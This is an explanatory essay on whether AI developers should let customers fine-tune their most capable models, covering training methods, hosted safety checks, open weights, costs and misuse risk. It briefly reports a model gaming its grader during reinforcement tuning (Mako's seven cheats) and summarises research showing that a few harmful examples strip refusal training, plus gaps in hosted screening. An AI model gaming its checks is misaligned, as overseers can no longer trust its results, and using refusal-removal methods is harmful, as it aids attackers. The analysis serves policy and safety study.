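# Whether AI developers should let customers fine-tune their most capable models

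## What fine-tuning access is, and who controls it

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on a smaller set of data, usually to make it better at one task. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model does, or adds a small set of new ones. Several companies that build large language models have sold fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer sends a file of examples and the company trains its model on them. Fine-tuning can also undo some of the effects of the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Each developer therefore has to decide which models customers may fine-tune, which customers may do it, and what it will check.

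A hospital and someone planning an attack could both open an account with an AI developer, choose its strongest model and upload a file to fine-tune it. The hospital has several thousand old patient notes, each with the diagnostic codes its staff assigned, and wants a model that codes new notes the same way. (OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* includes assigning codes from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases.) The attacker has chemistry papers and laboratory protocols and wants a model that will coach them through making a weapon. The developer sees only the account names and the files, and the attacker's file need not contain the word "weapon". Training the model for both may help with an attack, while refusing both would deny the hospital a tool it has good reason to want. Most of the disagreement about fine-tuning access is about how well a developer can tell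 these customers apart, and how much either could do without the developer's help.

### What the training changes

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. The model turns input text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights in one layer after another, and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Pre-training sets these weights. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the model, has it predict each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to make the actual next token more probable.

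A model that has only been pre-trained continues whatever text it gets, whether a recipe for bread or for nerve gas. The developer then trains it further, on far fewer examples and on human ratings of its answers, so that it answers questions helpfully and declines some of them. Training it to decline is called refusal training. Fine-tuning for a customer is much the same kind of process and changes the same weights, so it can weaken the refusals. Developers have no settled way to lock the refusals in place and let a customer train everything else. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) described the refusal methods of the time as fragile and easy to remove.

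The hospital can try cheaper options first. One is prompting, which means putting instructions and a few worked examples at the start of each request. Another is retrieval, in which software searches the hospital's coding manual for relevant pages and adds them to the prompt. Both techniques can change the model's output, so Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) is imprecise in saying that neither changes the model's behaviour. But both leave the model's weights, and therefore its refusal training, unchanged, and nothing carries over to the next request.

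Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* says that fine-tuning lets a customer train on more examples than a prompt can hold and then send shorter prompts, which cost less and get faster answers. Fine-tuning is a worse way to teach new facts. For those, OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) recommends retrieval, and it describes supervised fine-tuning as good for "emphasizing knowledge already present in the model". So the hospital would use retrieval for its manual and fine-tuning for its coders' habits. If tuning mostly brings out what a model already knows, the danger of letting the other customer tune it depends a good deal on how much dangerous knowledge it already holds, and strong models presumably hold more.

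### Three kinds of fine-tuning data

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies inputs paired with the outputs it wants. One line of the hospital's file would hold the text of a discharge note and its code. Training raises the total of $\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ over the file, where $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the customer's answer. This makes the model more likely to produce the customer's answers, token by token. The file can be tiny. According to OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, the minimum is ten examples, and improvements show from 50 to 100.

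In preference fine-tuning, each training example is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, named after the usual algorithm (DPO), gives an example in which the prompt asks how cold San Francisco is today. The preferred answer gives the day's high and low, and the rejected one says only that it is not particularly cold. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. A setting called beta, between 0 and 2, controls how closely the model keeps to its earlier behaviour, with higher values keeping it closer. The method suits matters of taste, such as the tone of a letter to a patient, where people can say which of two versions they prefer but could not write down a rule.

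Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a model on scores for its own answers instead of giving it answers to copy. Each line of training data holds a prompt and whatever a grader needs to score the model's answers. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the sample line asks whether a company has a dedicated security team, and includes the reference value "yes" with a one-sentence explanation. Half of the grader is code that checks the yes or no for an exact match, and the other half is a second model that rates the explanation between 0 and 1. For every prompt, the system samples several answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. It can also go wrong through reward hacking, where the model finds answers that score well without being right.

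Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes the same loop for Google's service, with the customer writing the scoring function. The training file therefore no longer shows a developer checking its customers' work everything a customer is teaching the model, because part of it is in the scoring function.

### Adapters

Retraining every weight would leave the provider with a complete new copy of the model for each customer, and for GPT-3 that copy takes up 350 gigabytes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a way round this which hosted services now commonly use. They freeze the original weights and train a small addition, an adapter. Where the model has a matrix of weights $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the tuned model uses

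$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is very small. Training touches only $A$ and $B$. A GPT-3 matrix with 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns has about 151 million entries; with $r = 4$, the two small matrices have about 98,000 between them. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's matrices in this way and got a customer's whole file down to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised models then need about 354 gigabytes of storage, against 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. In their tests quality held up, on a par with full fine-tuning or better.

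Microsoft and Google Cloud both fine-tune models with adapters. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers choose between training an adapter and updating all the weights, and considers an adapter sufficient for most purposes.

Freezing the base model does not protect its refusals, because the adapter adds its output to that of the frozen weights inside each layer, and the combined model can behave quite differently from the original. Freezing does, however, let the provider restore the original model exactly by removing the adapter. It also makes a customer's adapter of little use to anyone who lacks the base weights.

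### A hosted job from upload to monitoring

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer never holds the model's weights. The company that runs the service (the host) may be the model's developer, such as OpenAI, or a cloud company such as Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models on its own servers.

The customer starts the job by uploading a file with one example on each line and specifying the model and the fine-tuning method. The host then has everything in the file. In the hospital's case, that is a large number of patient notes, with the patients' identities included unless the hospital removed them first.

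The data then goes through an automated check. OpenAI runs it when the job starts rather than when the file is uploaded, and screens both the training data and the test data. Microsoft's check looks for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails, and the customer is not charged and gets a message naming the categories, according to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which dates from the period of GPT-4o. Customers may learn little else about why a job failed. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a customer complained that the company had rejected a file as unsafe even though it had accepted the same file for the older GPT-3.5 and its own moderation model had flagged nothing in it. Outsiders cannot verify that account, but a rejection like this could leave an honest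 customer guessing at the cause.

Then the host trains the model on its own machines. The customer can follow measures of progress, such as the average score on held-out examples, and try checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. In a reinforcement fine-tuning job, the customer can also pause training, and OpenAI screens the version saved at that point for safety before the customer can use it.

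After training, the host tests the tuned model. OpenAI scores it in thirteen categories, including hate, self-harm instructions and sexual content. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. No category is specific to chemical or biological weapons. The closest is "illicit", which covers advice on how to commit illicit acts, and OpenAI's example is shoplifting. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model, using thresholds that customers cannot change. It runs the test in a private workspace for each customer and keeps only the verdict on whether the model can be deployed. This protects the hospital's data, but it also means that the procedure doesn't require a person to read either customer's file.

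If the model passes, the host serves it, and the customer uses an identifier or a web endpoint to send it requests as it would to any other model. Under Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the Model Catalog*, a customer cannot download a model it has tuned through the service. The host can also end access to the tuned model. Tuned versions of GPT-4.1, for instance, will stop working when OpenAI shuts down GPT-4.1 itself, which OpenAI has scheduled for January 14, 2027.

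Monitoring continues for as long as the customer uses the model. At Microsoft, classifiers check prompts and answers for harmful content, and other software looks for patterns of abuse in a customer's usage over time. Microsoft staff may also review prompts and answers. Larger customers whose accounts the company manages can apply to have this monitoring modified, as a hospital with confidential records would be likely to do.

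Where the host and the developer are different companies, the developer sees much less. Microsoft does not pass customers' logs or content to the companies whose models it hosts, and its servers have no live connection to those companies. For models in its catalogue, it may give the publisher a customer's contact details and usage volume. The developer could then know that the hospital is a customer and how much it uses the model, but not what it asks.

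### When anyone can download the weights

Customers can fine-tune an open-weight model without going through a host. They download the weights, train them on their own or rented machines, and run the result where they like. Nobody checks the training file, tests the tuned model or monitors its use unless the customer does. Chan and colleagues noted in 2023 that tuning a downloaded model bypasses any filters a hosted service might apply, though they allowed that those filters may be easy to get around anyway. Their example of a misuser was a small group that wants to carry out a chemical attack. They worried about the next generation of models, since the models available then did not seem to help much with such an attack.

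A developer that releases a model's weights cannot take them back. It can publish a licence that forbids weapons work, but it cannot see how people use their copies and has no accounts to close. If someone finds a dangerous use a year after release, a developer that hosts its model can add a filter or withdraw the model for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better one and hope that people switch.

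Skill and hardware still limit what people do with downloaded weights, but hardware requirements keep falling. Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and Chan and colleagues cite later work that reduced memory use fifteenfold by combining adapters with lower-precision weights.

The hospital may well prefer this arrangement because its patient notes never leave the building. Chan and colleagues also point to academic researchers, who need to tune models in order to study them, and to speakers of small languages, whom no central developer is likely to serve. How much hosted tuning differs in risk is disputed. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) has argued that tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, even though the customer never gets the weights.

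### The developer's options

A developer with a new and very capable model can choose among five policies:

1. No tuning. Customers use the model as it is, with prompting and retrieval.
2. Tuning of weaker models only. The hospital can train last year's model or a smaller one. Google Cloud's reinforcement service, for example, lists only Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which come from its lighter lines.
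3. Tuning for vetted customers. The developer checks who the hospital is and what it wants before it opens the strong model. Microsoft (2026) describes its reinforcement tuning of GPT-5 as "gated", which suggests an arrangement of this sort.
4. Tuning for everyone, with the checks of a hosted job.
5. Open weights.

Developers combine these policies. One company may let anyone fine-tune its small models, let only a few customers fine-tune its strongest, and release a third model for download. It may also allow supervised tuning of a model but not reinforcement tuning. The first four policies are reversible in a way that the fifth is not. OpenAI, for example, has already closed its tuning platform to new users.

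A developer can also meet some demand for a less restrictive model without giving anyone tuning access. It can train a permissive variant, which refuses less in a single field such as computer security, and give it only to vetted customers. The developer then chooses all the training data, knows which restrictions it has loosened, and has one model to test. With vetted tuning, every customer produces a different model, and each needs its own test. A permissive variant may be enough for a security firm whose only complaint is that the ordinary model refuses legitimate work. It doesn't help the hospital, which never ran into a refusal and wants its notes coded the way its own staff code them.

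## What customers gain by tuning a strong model

*Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* reports that Llama-3.2-1B, a very small open-weight model, almost never gave the exact diagnostic code before tuning. After two rounds of tuning, it gave the exact code for 97% of sentences that contained a single diagnosis. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini went from under 4% to 94%. On full clinical notes, Llama's exact-match rate was zero after the first round and only 69% after the second.

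These figures are weak evidence on whether a developer should offer tuning, because they measure gains over the bare model, and a hospital would try prompting and retrieval before tuning. The case for tuning depends on how much it improves on the best prompt for the same model, which is usually a good deal less than these figures suggest.

### Accuracy against a well-written prompt

Tao, Satija and colleagues (2026) compared tuning with prompting about as fairly as anyone has in *Fine-tuning and structured prompting strategies for question answering*. Their group maintains a Stanford database on HIV drug resistance and wanted a model to answer 16 fixed questions about each new research paper, such as which virus genes the researchers sequenced. They tuned three models on 250 papers, with the right answer and an explanation for every question. They then used the same 250 papers to write if-then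 rules for each question and put the rules in a prompt for the untuned models, so both methods drew on the same expertise. They tested the models on 150 papers that none of them had trained on.

Tuning mostly raised precision, the share of a model's findings that are correct. Precision rose 5% for GPT-4o mini, 16% for Llama-3.1-70B and 8% for Llama-3.1-8B, though only the Llama-3.1-70B gain was statistically significant. The written rules mostly raised recall, the share of correct findings that a model picks up, by 6%, 7% and 18% for the same three models, in that order. Giving the tuned models the rules as well did not improve results further. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on two of the questions.

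| Question and model | Untuned | Untuned with rules | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which drugs had the patients received? GPT-4o mini | 62.7 | 62.0 | 80.7 |
| Same question, Llama-3.1-70B | 43.3 | 72.0 | 70.7 |
| Same question, Llama-3.1-8B | 51.3 | 54.7 | 64.7 |
| Which countries did the samples come from? GPT-4o mini | 80.7 | 85.3 | 92.0 |
| Same question, Llama-3.1-70B | 80.0 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| Same question, Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3 | 80.0 | 74.7 |

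On the drugs question, the rules did not improve GPT-4o mini's score, while tuning raised it by 18 points. Llama-3.1-70B gained slightly more from the rules than from tuning. So a customer's report that prompting could not do a job may be true of one model but false of another. The wording of the prompt also matters. In earlier work, the same group gave GPT-4 a general 2,000-word instruction sheet, and its answers did not improve.

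*Leveraging large language models for rare disease named entity recognition* reports a similar pattern in finding the names of rare diseases in text. GPT-4o mini with instructions alone reached an F1 score (a 0-to-1 measure combining precision and recall) of 0.702. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the score to 0.776, and tuning raised it to 0.837, so the examples accounted for a little over half of the total gain. Tuning had a larger advantage on ordinary diseases, where the tuned model scored 0.702 and the best prompt with examples scored 0.518.

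The evidence least favourable to tuning concerns automatically written prompts. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that tries a system on a few practice tasks and collects the transcripts, scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages. A language model uses these to diagnose what went wrong and rewrite the instructions. The program keeps rewrites that score better and continues developing any prompt that is the best so far on at least one task, so that it does not spend its whole budget refining one idea.

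Agrawal and colleagues compared improving the prompts with reinforcement fine-tuning on Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model. Averaged over six tests, the untouched model scored 45.2, the tuned model 48.9, and the untuned model with improved prompts 54.9. Improving the prompts gave higher scores than tuning on five of the six tests and took about 3,900 practice attempts on average, against 24,000 for tuning. Tuning scored higher only on AIME, a competition mathematics exam, by 38 to 32, a lead of about two of the exam's 30 problems.

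There are reasons to discount this a little. Agrawal and colleagues were testing their own program, and they did not test supervised tuning. They also note that recent work on reinforcement learning uses up to hundreds of thousands of attempts, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap. But when they ran the program on GPT-4.1 mini, a closed model, better prompts alone raised its average from 53.0 to 65.2. If a customer sees a ten-point gain from tuning over the default prompt, a better prompt might have produced the same gain.

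Small models seem to gain more from tuning. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) compared ten of them on 1,000 clinical notes, using prompts the models had generated themselves as the baseline. The score of one model with seven billion weights rose from 0.429 to 0.666 after supervised tuning, and to 0.714 when preference tuning was added. The effects of supervised tuning alone were uneven across the ten models.

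### Format and tone

Many customers tune for consistency, such as the same headings in every report or a tone that suits the brand, and tuned models do well at this. In *From “people also ask” to clarifying questions for conversational search*, models rewrote search questions into a set form. Tuned versions of two lightweight models scored 0.62 and 0.57 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the wording of a reference answer on a scale up to 1. The best prompted model scored 0.46. Gemma-3, one of the two lightweight models, scored at most 0.20 with prompting alone.

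BLEU, which measures overlap with reference answers, favours a tuned model because tuning teaches the wording those answers use. *Development and expert evaluation of a culturally adapted large language model* describes a model that plays a Malay-speaking patient so that students can practise taking a medical history. The tuned version scored highest, and putting 5 or 15 examples in the prompt gave lower scores than giving none. But an automated judge awarded the scores, and the researchers warned that it might similarly favour answers that resembled its own reading of the marking scheme.

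Consistency also means keeping to standing instructions when a user tries to override them. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) tested an open Llama model with eight billion weights on Tensor Trust, a set of such attempts. The model scored 46.9 after preference tuning alone and 78.5 when supervised tuning came first. No customer could get all of that improvement by writing a longer prompt, since the weakness lies in how the model treats prompts. A developer, however, can do this kind of training once for all its customers, and OpenAI says that it has. Its email to customers about closing its tuning service, quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, describes models like GPT-5.5 as "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models". OpenAI had an interest in saying so because it was closing the service, but the claim is plausible,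 and for format it is probably right. Only a year earlier, OpenAI had recommended tuning to businesses as the "tailored option".

### Small models doing a large model's work

A tuned small model can sometimes replace a large one at a fraction of the price. *Supervised Fine-Tuning or In-Context Learning?* (2025) cites an experiment on finding medical terms in patient records, in which better prompts raised GPT-4's F1 score from 0.804 to 0.861, still below that of BioClinicalBERT, a far smaller model specialised in medical text. In *Toward Cross-Hospital Deployment of Natural Language Processing Systems*, GPT-4o with a few worked examples also did worse than a small tuned model from the BERT family on disease names in Japanese records.

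The price difference can be large. Jesson compared supervised and reinforcement tuning in *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?*, written for TensorZero, a company that sells tools for building with language models. On extracting names from text, supervised tuning of GPT-4.1 mini on 127 examples gave better results than reinforcement tuning of o4-mini, a reasoning model, on ten examples. The tuned GPT-4.1 mini also cost an eleventh as much to run and answered three times as fast.

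This gain is real, but it comes from tuning weak models, so it gives a developer no reason to open its strongest one to tuning. In the HIV study, tuning did not significantly improve the smallest model's overall accuracy, which Tao and colleagues attribute to small models having too little capacity for long documents. A small tuned model might therefore be enough for a hospital with short, uniform notes but not for one whose notes run to many pages.

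### Training on outcomes

The best argument for tuning a strong model is that some behaviour is hard to get from any prompt because nobody can write down the rule for it. Reinforcement fine-tuning avoids this problem because it needs only a way to score the result. Most of the evidence on current strong models comes from the companies selling the service, and the figures in the next three paragraphs are from their own case studies.

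In *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*, a 2025 conference talk in New York, Zi and Hang of OpenAI's fine-tuning team describe tuning for agents, which are models that carry out a task by calling tools such as a search engine or a code runner. During training, the model calls the customer's real tools. In OpenAI's example, the model had to answer questions about company finances by searching 2,800 reports, with at most ten tool calls. Over about 50 training steps, its average score rose from 0.53 to 0.65, and it used fewer tool calls and fewer words of reasoning.

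Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, used the method to teach a model which files it should edit. A hundred examples improved the model by about five points, and a thousand improved it by ten. Mako used only about 100 prompts to train GPT-5 to write kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips, for which little public example code exists. The trained model first found seven ways to cheat the grader, and Mako's staff had to read its attempts by hand to find and block these cheats. After that, when the best of three attempts was counted each time, the model beat the previous best by about 72%.

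Ambience's work is closest to the hospital's. It tuned an agent to choose among some 70,000 billing codes, and the agent's F1 score rose by five points while its response time fell by 18%. VentureBeat also relayed OpenAI's figure that Ambience's model scored 12 points above physicians, but that doesn't show whether tuning helped, since a prompted model might have beaten them too. The same report credits Harvey, a legal AI company, with a 20% gain in extracting citations. Zi and Hang advise customers to improve their prompts before fine-tuning, so some of these firms had presumably done so. But their talk never gives a score for the same agent, untuned, with the best available prompt, which is needed to measure how much tuning added.

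Jesson's small test is more independent, and its results are more mixed. Reinforcement tuning on only two conversations clearly helped o4-mini with command-line tasks, while supervised tuning made GPT-4.1 mini worse at them. On a customer service test, supervised tuning did better, and reinforcement tuning left o4-mini worse than before. A customer can't safely assume that the more expensive method is better.

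Gains from tuning can be overtaken quickly, as happened to Cosine, another maker of coding agents. In August 2024 its tuned version of GPT-4o set a record of 43.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real faults in software projects. A year later OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 without customer tuning, and scores above 80% followed. By February 2026 OpenAI had stopped treating the test as a good measure of coding ability, partly because models had seen some of its problems in training. Zi and Hang report that Cosine, using reinforcement tuning and an agent with more than 30 tools, has again beaten the leading models on SWE-bench, though they give no score. Tuning may well have put Cosine ahead both times, but its 2024 lead lasted only months.

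### Whether better models end the need

Cosine's first record is the kind of result people have in mind when they say that stronger models make tuning unnecessary. Arize's *The end of fine-tuning* gives the fullest version of this argument. A team that uses an untuned model can still improve its instructions, retrieved documents, tools and output checks. These changes take minutes, anyone on the team can read and understand them, and they carry over to a new model. Arize sells software for this kind of work, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

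Still, the parts of the argument that researchers have tested hold up fairly well. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, prompts that the program had written for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by nine points without any changes. Tuned weights can't be transferred between models this way. Tao and colleagues found that a model answered more accurately when given a whole paper than when given retrieved passages, so a model that can read long documents needs less supporting software.

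Tuning doesn't necessarily add less as models get stronger. In the HIV study, tuning significantly improved overall accuracy for the two more capable models but not for the smallest. That is one experiment with three models, none of them new, but OpenAI's advice on reinforcement tuning suggests why the pattern might continue. The method fails when a model never succeeds at a task or already gets the maximum score. A better base model reaches the maximum on some tasks, where tuning can't improve it further. It also starts to succeed occasionally on harder tasks that earlier models always failed, which makes those tasks trainable. Coding a plain discharge note may already be too easy for tuning to help, while writing kernels for a new chip seems to have become trainable.

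Some companies have meanwhile stepped up their training. Cursor, whose code editor suggests the next edit as a programmer types, handles over 400 million requests a day for that feature. It trains on whether programmers accept or reject each suggestion and gives users an updated model within about two hours. According to Arize, this led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. It is hard to see how a prompt could capture the lessons of so many rejections. But Cursor and Cognition do this with weights they control, a research team and, in Cognition's case, thousands of chips. Their example shows that training on usage data is worthwhile at that scale, but not that they need a closed model's developer to let them fine-tune it.

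*The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* argues that developers now train their models to work with their own products and tools, which makes the models harder to use with anyone else's. Tuning used to let a customer undo some of this. Without it, the customer is more or less locked in. Zi and Hang came close to conceding this when they told their audience that a model will work well from the start if a customer's tools look like those OpenAI trains on, such as the command-line tools of its coding agent Codex, but may otherwise call the wrong tools or call them too often. A customer that can't tune can still redesign its tools to look like OpenAI's, which solves the practical problem but makes the customer more dependent on OpenAI.

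*RLPE* (2026) describes a method for customers who can only send requests to a strong model. They train a model they do control to write prompts for the strong one, using the strong model's resulting performance as the training signal. If this works reliably, customers could get a good part of what they want from tuning without changing the strong model's weights or refusals.

### The bill for one job

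The training fee for supervised tuning is very small. Jesson paid 41 cents to tune GPT-4.1 mini on all 127 examples of the name-finding task. Reinforcement tuning costs much more, since OpenAI charged $100 an hour to train o4-mini. Tuning on ten examples cost $65.07, including about $15 for grading, and Jesson estimated $134 for the full set. For the command-line job, reinforcement tuning on two conversations cost $169, while supervised tuning on the same two cost 70 cents.

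Then the customer pays to use the model. Google Cloud charges 1.5 times the base price for requests to a tuned model, from Gemini 3 onward. Whether the customer still saves depends on how much shorter its prompts become. Suppose each request holds a note of $n$ tokens, with $P$ tokens of instructions and examples for the untuned model and only $s$ for the tuned one. If the answers are short enough to ignore, the tuned model is cheaper when

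$$P + n > 1.5\,(s + n)$$

If a hospital uses a model to process a 1,000-token note, the untuned model might need a 4,000-token prompt and the tuned one a 100-token prompt, at 1.5 times the price per token. The untuned model reads 5,000 tokens. The tuned model reads 1,100, which cost as much as 1,650 at the untuned price, so the hospital saves two thirds. But providers commonly discount text that stays the same from one request to the next. If the 4,000 tokens of instructions cost a tenth of the normal price, the untuned request costs the equivalent of 1,400 tokens, and the tuned model is about 18% more expensive. Long reasoning before the answer adds to the tuned model's extra cost, because the higher price applies to that text too. So tuning often cuts the bill when it lets a customer move to a smaller model, but may well raise it when the customer stays on the same one.

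Customers who run open models themselves can also need more computing time after tuning. Tao and colleagues needed 26 hours of graphics-chip time to test their tuned Llama-3.1-8B, compared with two hours for the untuned one. The extra time was probably avoidable and due to how they ran the adapters, since a customer can add the adapter's update $BA$ to the original weights $W_0$ once and serve the result as an ordinary model.

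Staff time is likely to outweigh all of these. The HIV group had to supply 4,000 answers with explanations, 16 for each of 250 papers, and performance was still rising as they added papers. Mako's staff had to look for cheating by the model. Some of this work must be repeated when the underlying model is retired, because the tuned model is lost with it. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model. Customers could first tune o4-mini in May 2025, and their tuned versions will stop working on October 23, 2026, about 17 months later. OpenAI will retire the first GPT-5 on December 11, sixteen months after its release, and any tuned version should stop working then too.

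Asked about this, Hang said the customer keeps its data, tools and grader, selects the new model from a menu and runs the training again. That works only if the new model is on the menu. OpenAI lists untuned models as replacements for the tuned ones it is retiring, and it will accept no new training jobs after January 6, 2027. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* asked whether the money spent on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be lost. Most of it will be once OpenAI retires that base model, though the customer will still have the examples it collected.

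### Who loses when strong models stay closed to tuning

If customers can't tune the most capable models, those who want a fixed format or a house style lose very little, because a current model with a decent prompt mostly meets that need. Those who want a cheaper model lose nothing as long as they can still tune some small model, whether hosted or downloaded. Companies like Cursor lose the chance to start from the strongest base, but they have the people and chips to train a different model.

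Small specialist firms lose the most when they can't tune a strong model. Experts agree on the right answer to their task, a strong model gets it right some of the time, and the data that would teach it the rest has never been public. When OpenAI opened reinforcement tuning of o4-mini, The Decoder reported the view of Rohan Pandey, a researcher there, that it could be especially valuable to start-ups that train specialised agents on rare data. He was promoting his employer's product, but Mako fits his description closely, with about a hundred prompts and a subject on which there was little code to learn from. A firm like that can tune an open-weight model instead, but it then needs its own engineers and hardware, and a base model that already succeeds sometimes.

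The hospital falls somewhere in between. If Ambience's five-point gain carried over to its notes, the improvement would be worth having across tens of thousands of records a year. But the hospital might get part of that gain from a better prompt, and another part from tuning a smaller model on its own machines. Nobody has published a comparison showing how much more it would gain by tuning a strong model.

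## How tuning access adds to misuse risk

An attacker with an ordinary account can already ask a developer's strongest model questions. Letting the attacker tune that model adds risk if the training makes it answer questions it would otherwise refuse, or makes it better at something dangerous. An honest customer can also cause harm by accident, because training on one task sometimes changes how the model behaves on others. There is strong evidence that tuning weakens refusals, fairly good evidence that it can change behaviour in unintended ways, and much less evidence about how far it adds dangerous skill.

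### Lost refusals

Later work on lost refusals builds on an experiment that Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of eleven kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. They put these requests to two models before and after tuning them on 10, 50 or 100 other harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. They tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, and they tuned Meta's open-weight model Llama-2-7b-Chat themselves. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. The table shows the percentage of answers rated 5 before and after tuning. The starting rates differ because the standing instructions to the model differed between datasets.

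| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten examples cost less than $0.20, and training Llama on them took five weight updates. The developers had used thousands or millions of examples to make these models safe, and Qi and colleagues concluded that this safety training changes a model only superficially. They told OpenAI before they published, so the company may have fixed part of the problem since.

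The two lower rows matter more for honest customers. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, like the data a business might use, and one pass through either was enough to erode refusals in both models. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its earlier training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with its caution. Larger and less stable updates generally eroded refusals more. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected.

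When fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's refusals, people other than the customer can misuse it. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that tunes a model into a tutor for high school students and trusts the original safety training to hold. The tutor teaches well, so nobody notices that it will now answer requests the original model would have declined. The hospital runs a smaller risk because its model reads notes and returns codes, and few outsiders can query it.

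Fine-tuning still weakens refusals in newer open-weight models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that in the ten-example experiment, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to more than 70% of test requests after tuning. A more capable Qwen model with 14 billion weights lost its refusals just as badly. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that models also often refuse substantially less after tuning on ordinary specialist data. The size of the effect varies considerably. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which harmless tuning raised harmful answers by only 6.5% in models of the standard design.

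These are mostly small models, and results from an open-weight model with two billion weights are weak evidence about a company's flagship. The closed model in Qi's experiment was a generation behind GPT-4. Still, researchers have found the effect in every model size they have tested this way, and I see no reason in these results to expect refusals to hold up better in a larger model.

Refusal counts are also a rough measure of danger, because a fall in refusals tends to overstate the rise in harmful answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), researchers tuned models on Alpaca and scored the same answers for both compliance and harm. The compliance score was generally higher, because a model can respond to a harmful request with something safe that is not a refusal.

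### Why a stronger model raises the stakes

Suppose $N$ people want a model's help with an attack. Before tuning the model helps with probability $c_0$, and after tuning with probability $c_1$. Let $u$ be the average harm that its help adds, beyond what the same person could have done with other tools, such as an open-weight model. The extra harm from lost refusals is then roughly

$$N\,(c_1 - c_0)\,u$$

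Qi and colleagues found that tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised the share of harmful requests it complied with by about 87 percentage points. How much the model's answers help an attacker depends on what it knows and can do. In 2023 they probably gave almost no help with the worst attacks, since Chan and colleagues judged that the models of the time did not seem to help with chemical weapons. A stronger model might correct a would-be attacker's mistakes or explain why a step failed, and the same 87-point increase would then do far more harm. A developer can therefore reasonably let anyone tune a weak model but hesitate over a strong one, even if tuning removes refusals equally well from both.

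OpenAI already treats biology and chemistry as special cases. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may restrict or block users whose activity in those fields looks suspicious.

### Added skill

Tuning that removes a model's refusals gives users access to what the model already knows. Tuning might also teach the model something new, or make it more reliable at a dangerous task, and Chan and colleagues explain how this could lead to more attacks. They assume that the benefit an attacker sees in an attack depends on the attacker's motives, which tuning doesn't affect. But a model that can coach a small group through an attack makes the attack easier, while the same technology may help governments monitor or deter the group, which makes the attack harder or riskier. Chan and colleagues expect the first effect to be larger, so that some people who would have been deterred go ahead.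 They allow that better defences could still reduce the total harm, for instance if tuned models find software flaws before attackers do.

Their paper is about downloadable models, though they think many of its arguments carry over to closed ones. They reason about the risk but don't measure it. The direct test is to score a model on dangerous tasks, tune it on dangerous material and score it again, as OpenAI has done with its own open-weight model. The experiments on refusals can't replace this test because they measure whether a model will help, not whether its help is any good.

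Evidence from ordinary customers suggests that supervised tuning mostly brings out what a model already knows. It also requires examples of correct answers. A group that lacks the expertise for an attack can't easily write those examples, and a group that can write them needs less help from a model. Tuning on published papers instead would add little, because the group could put the papers in the prompt.

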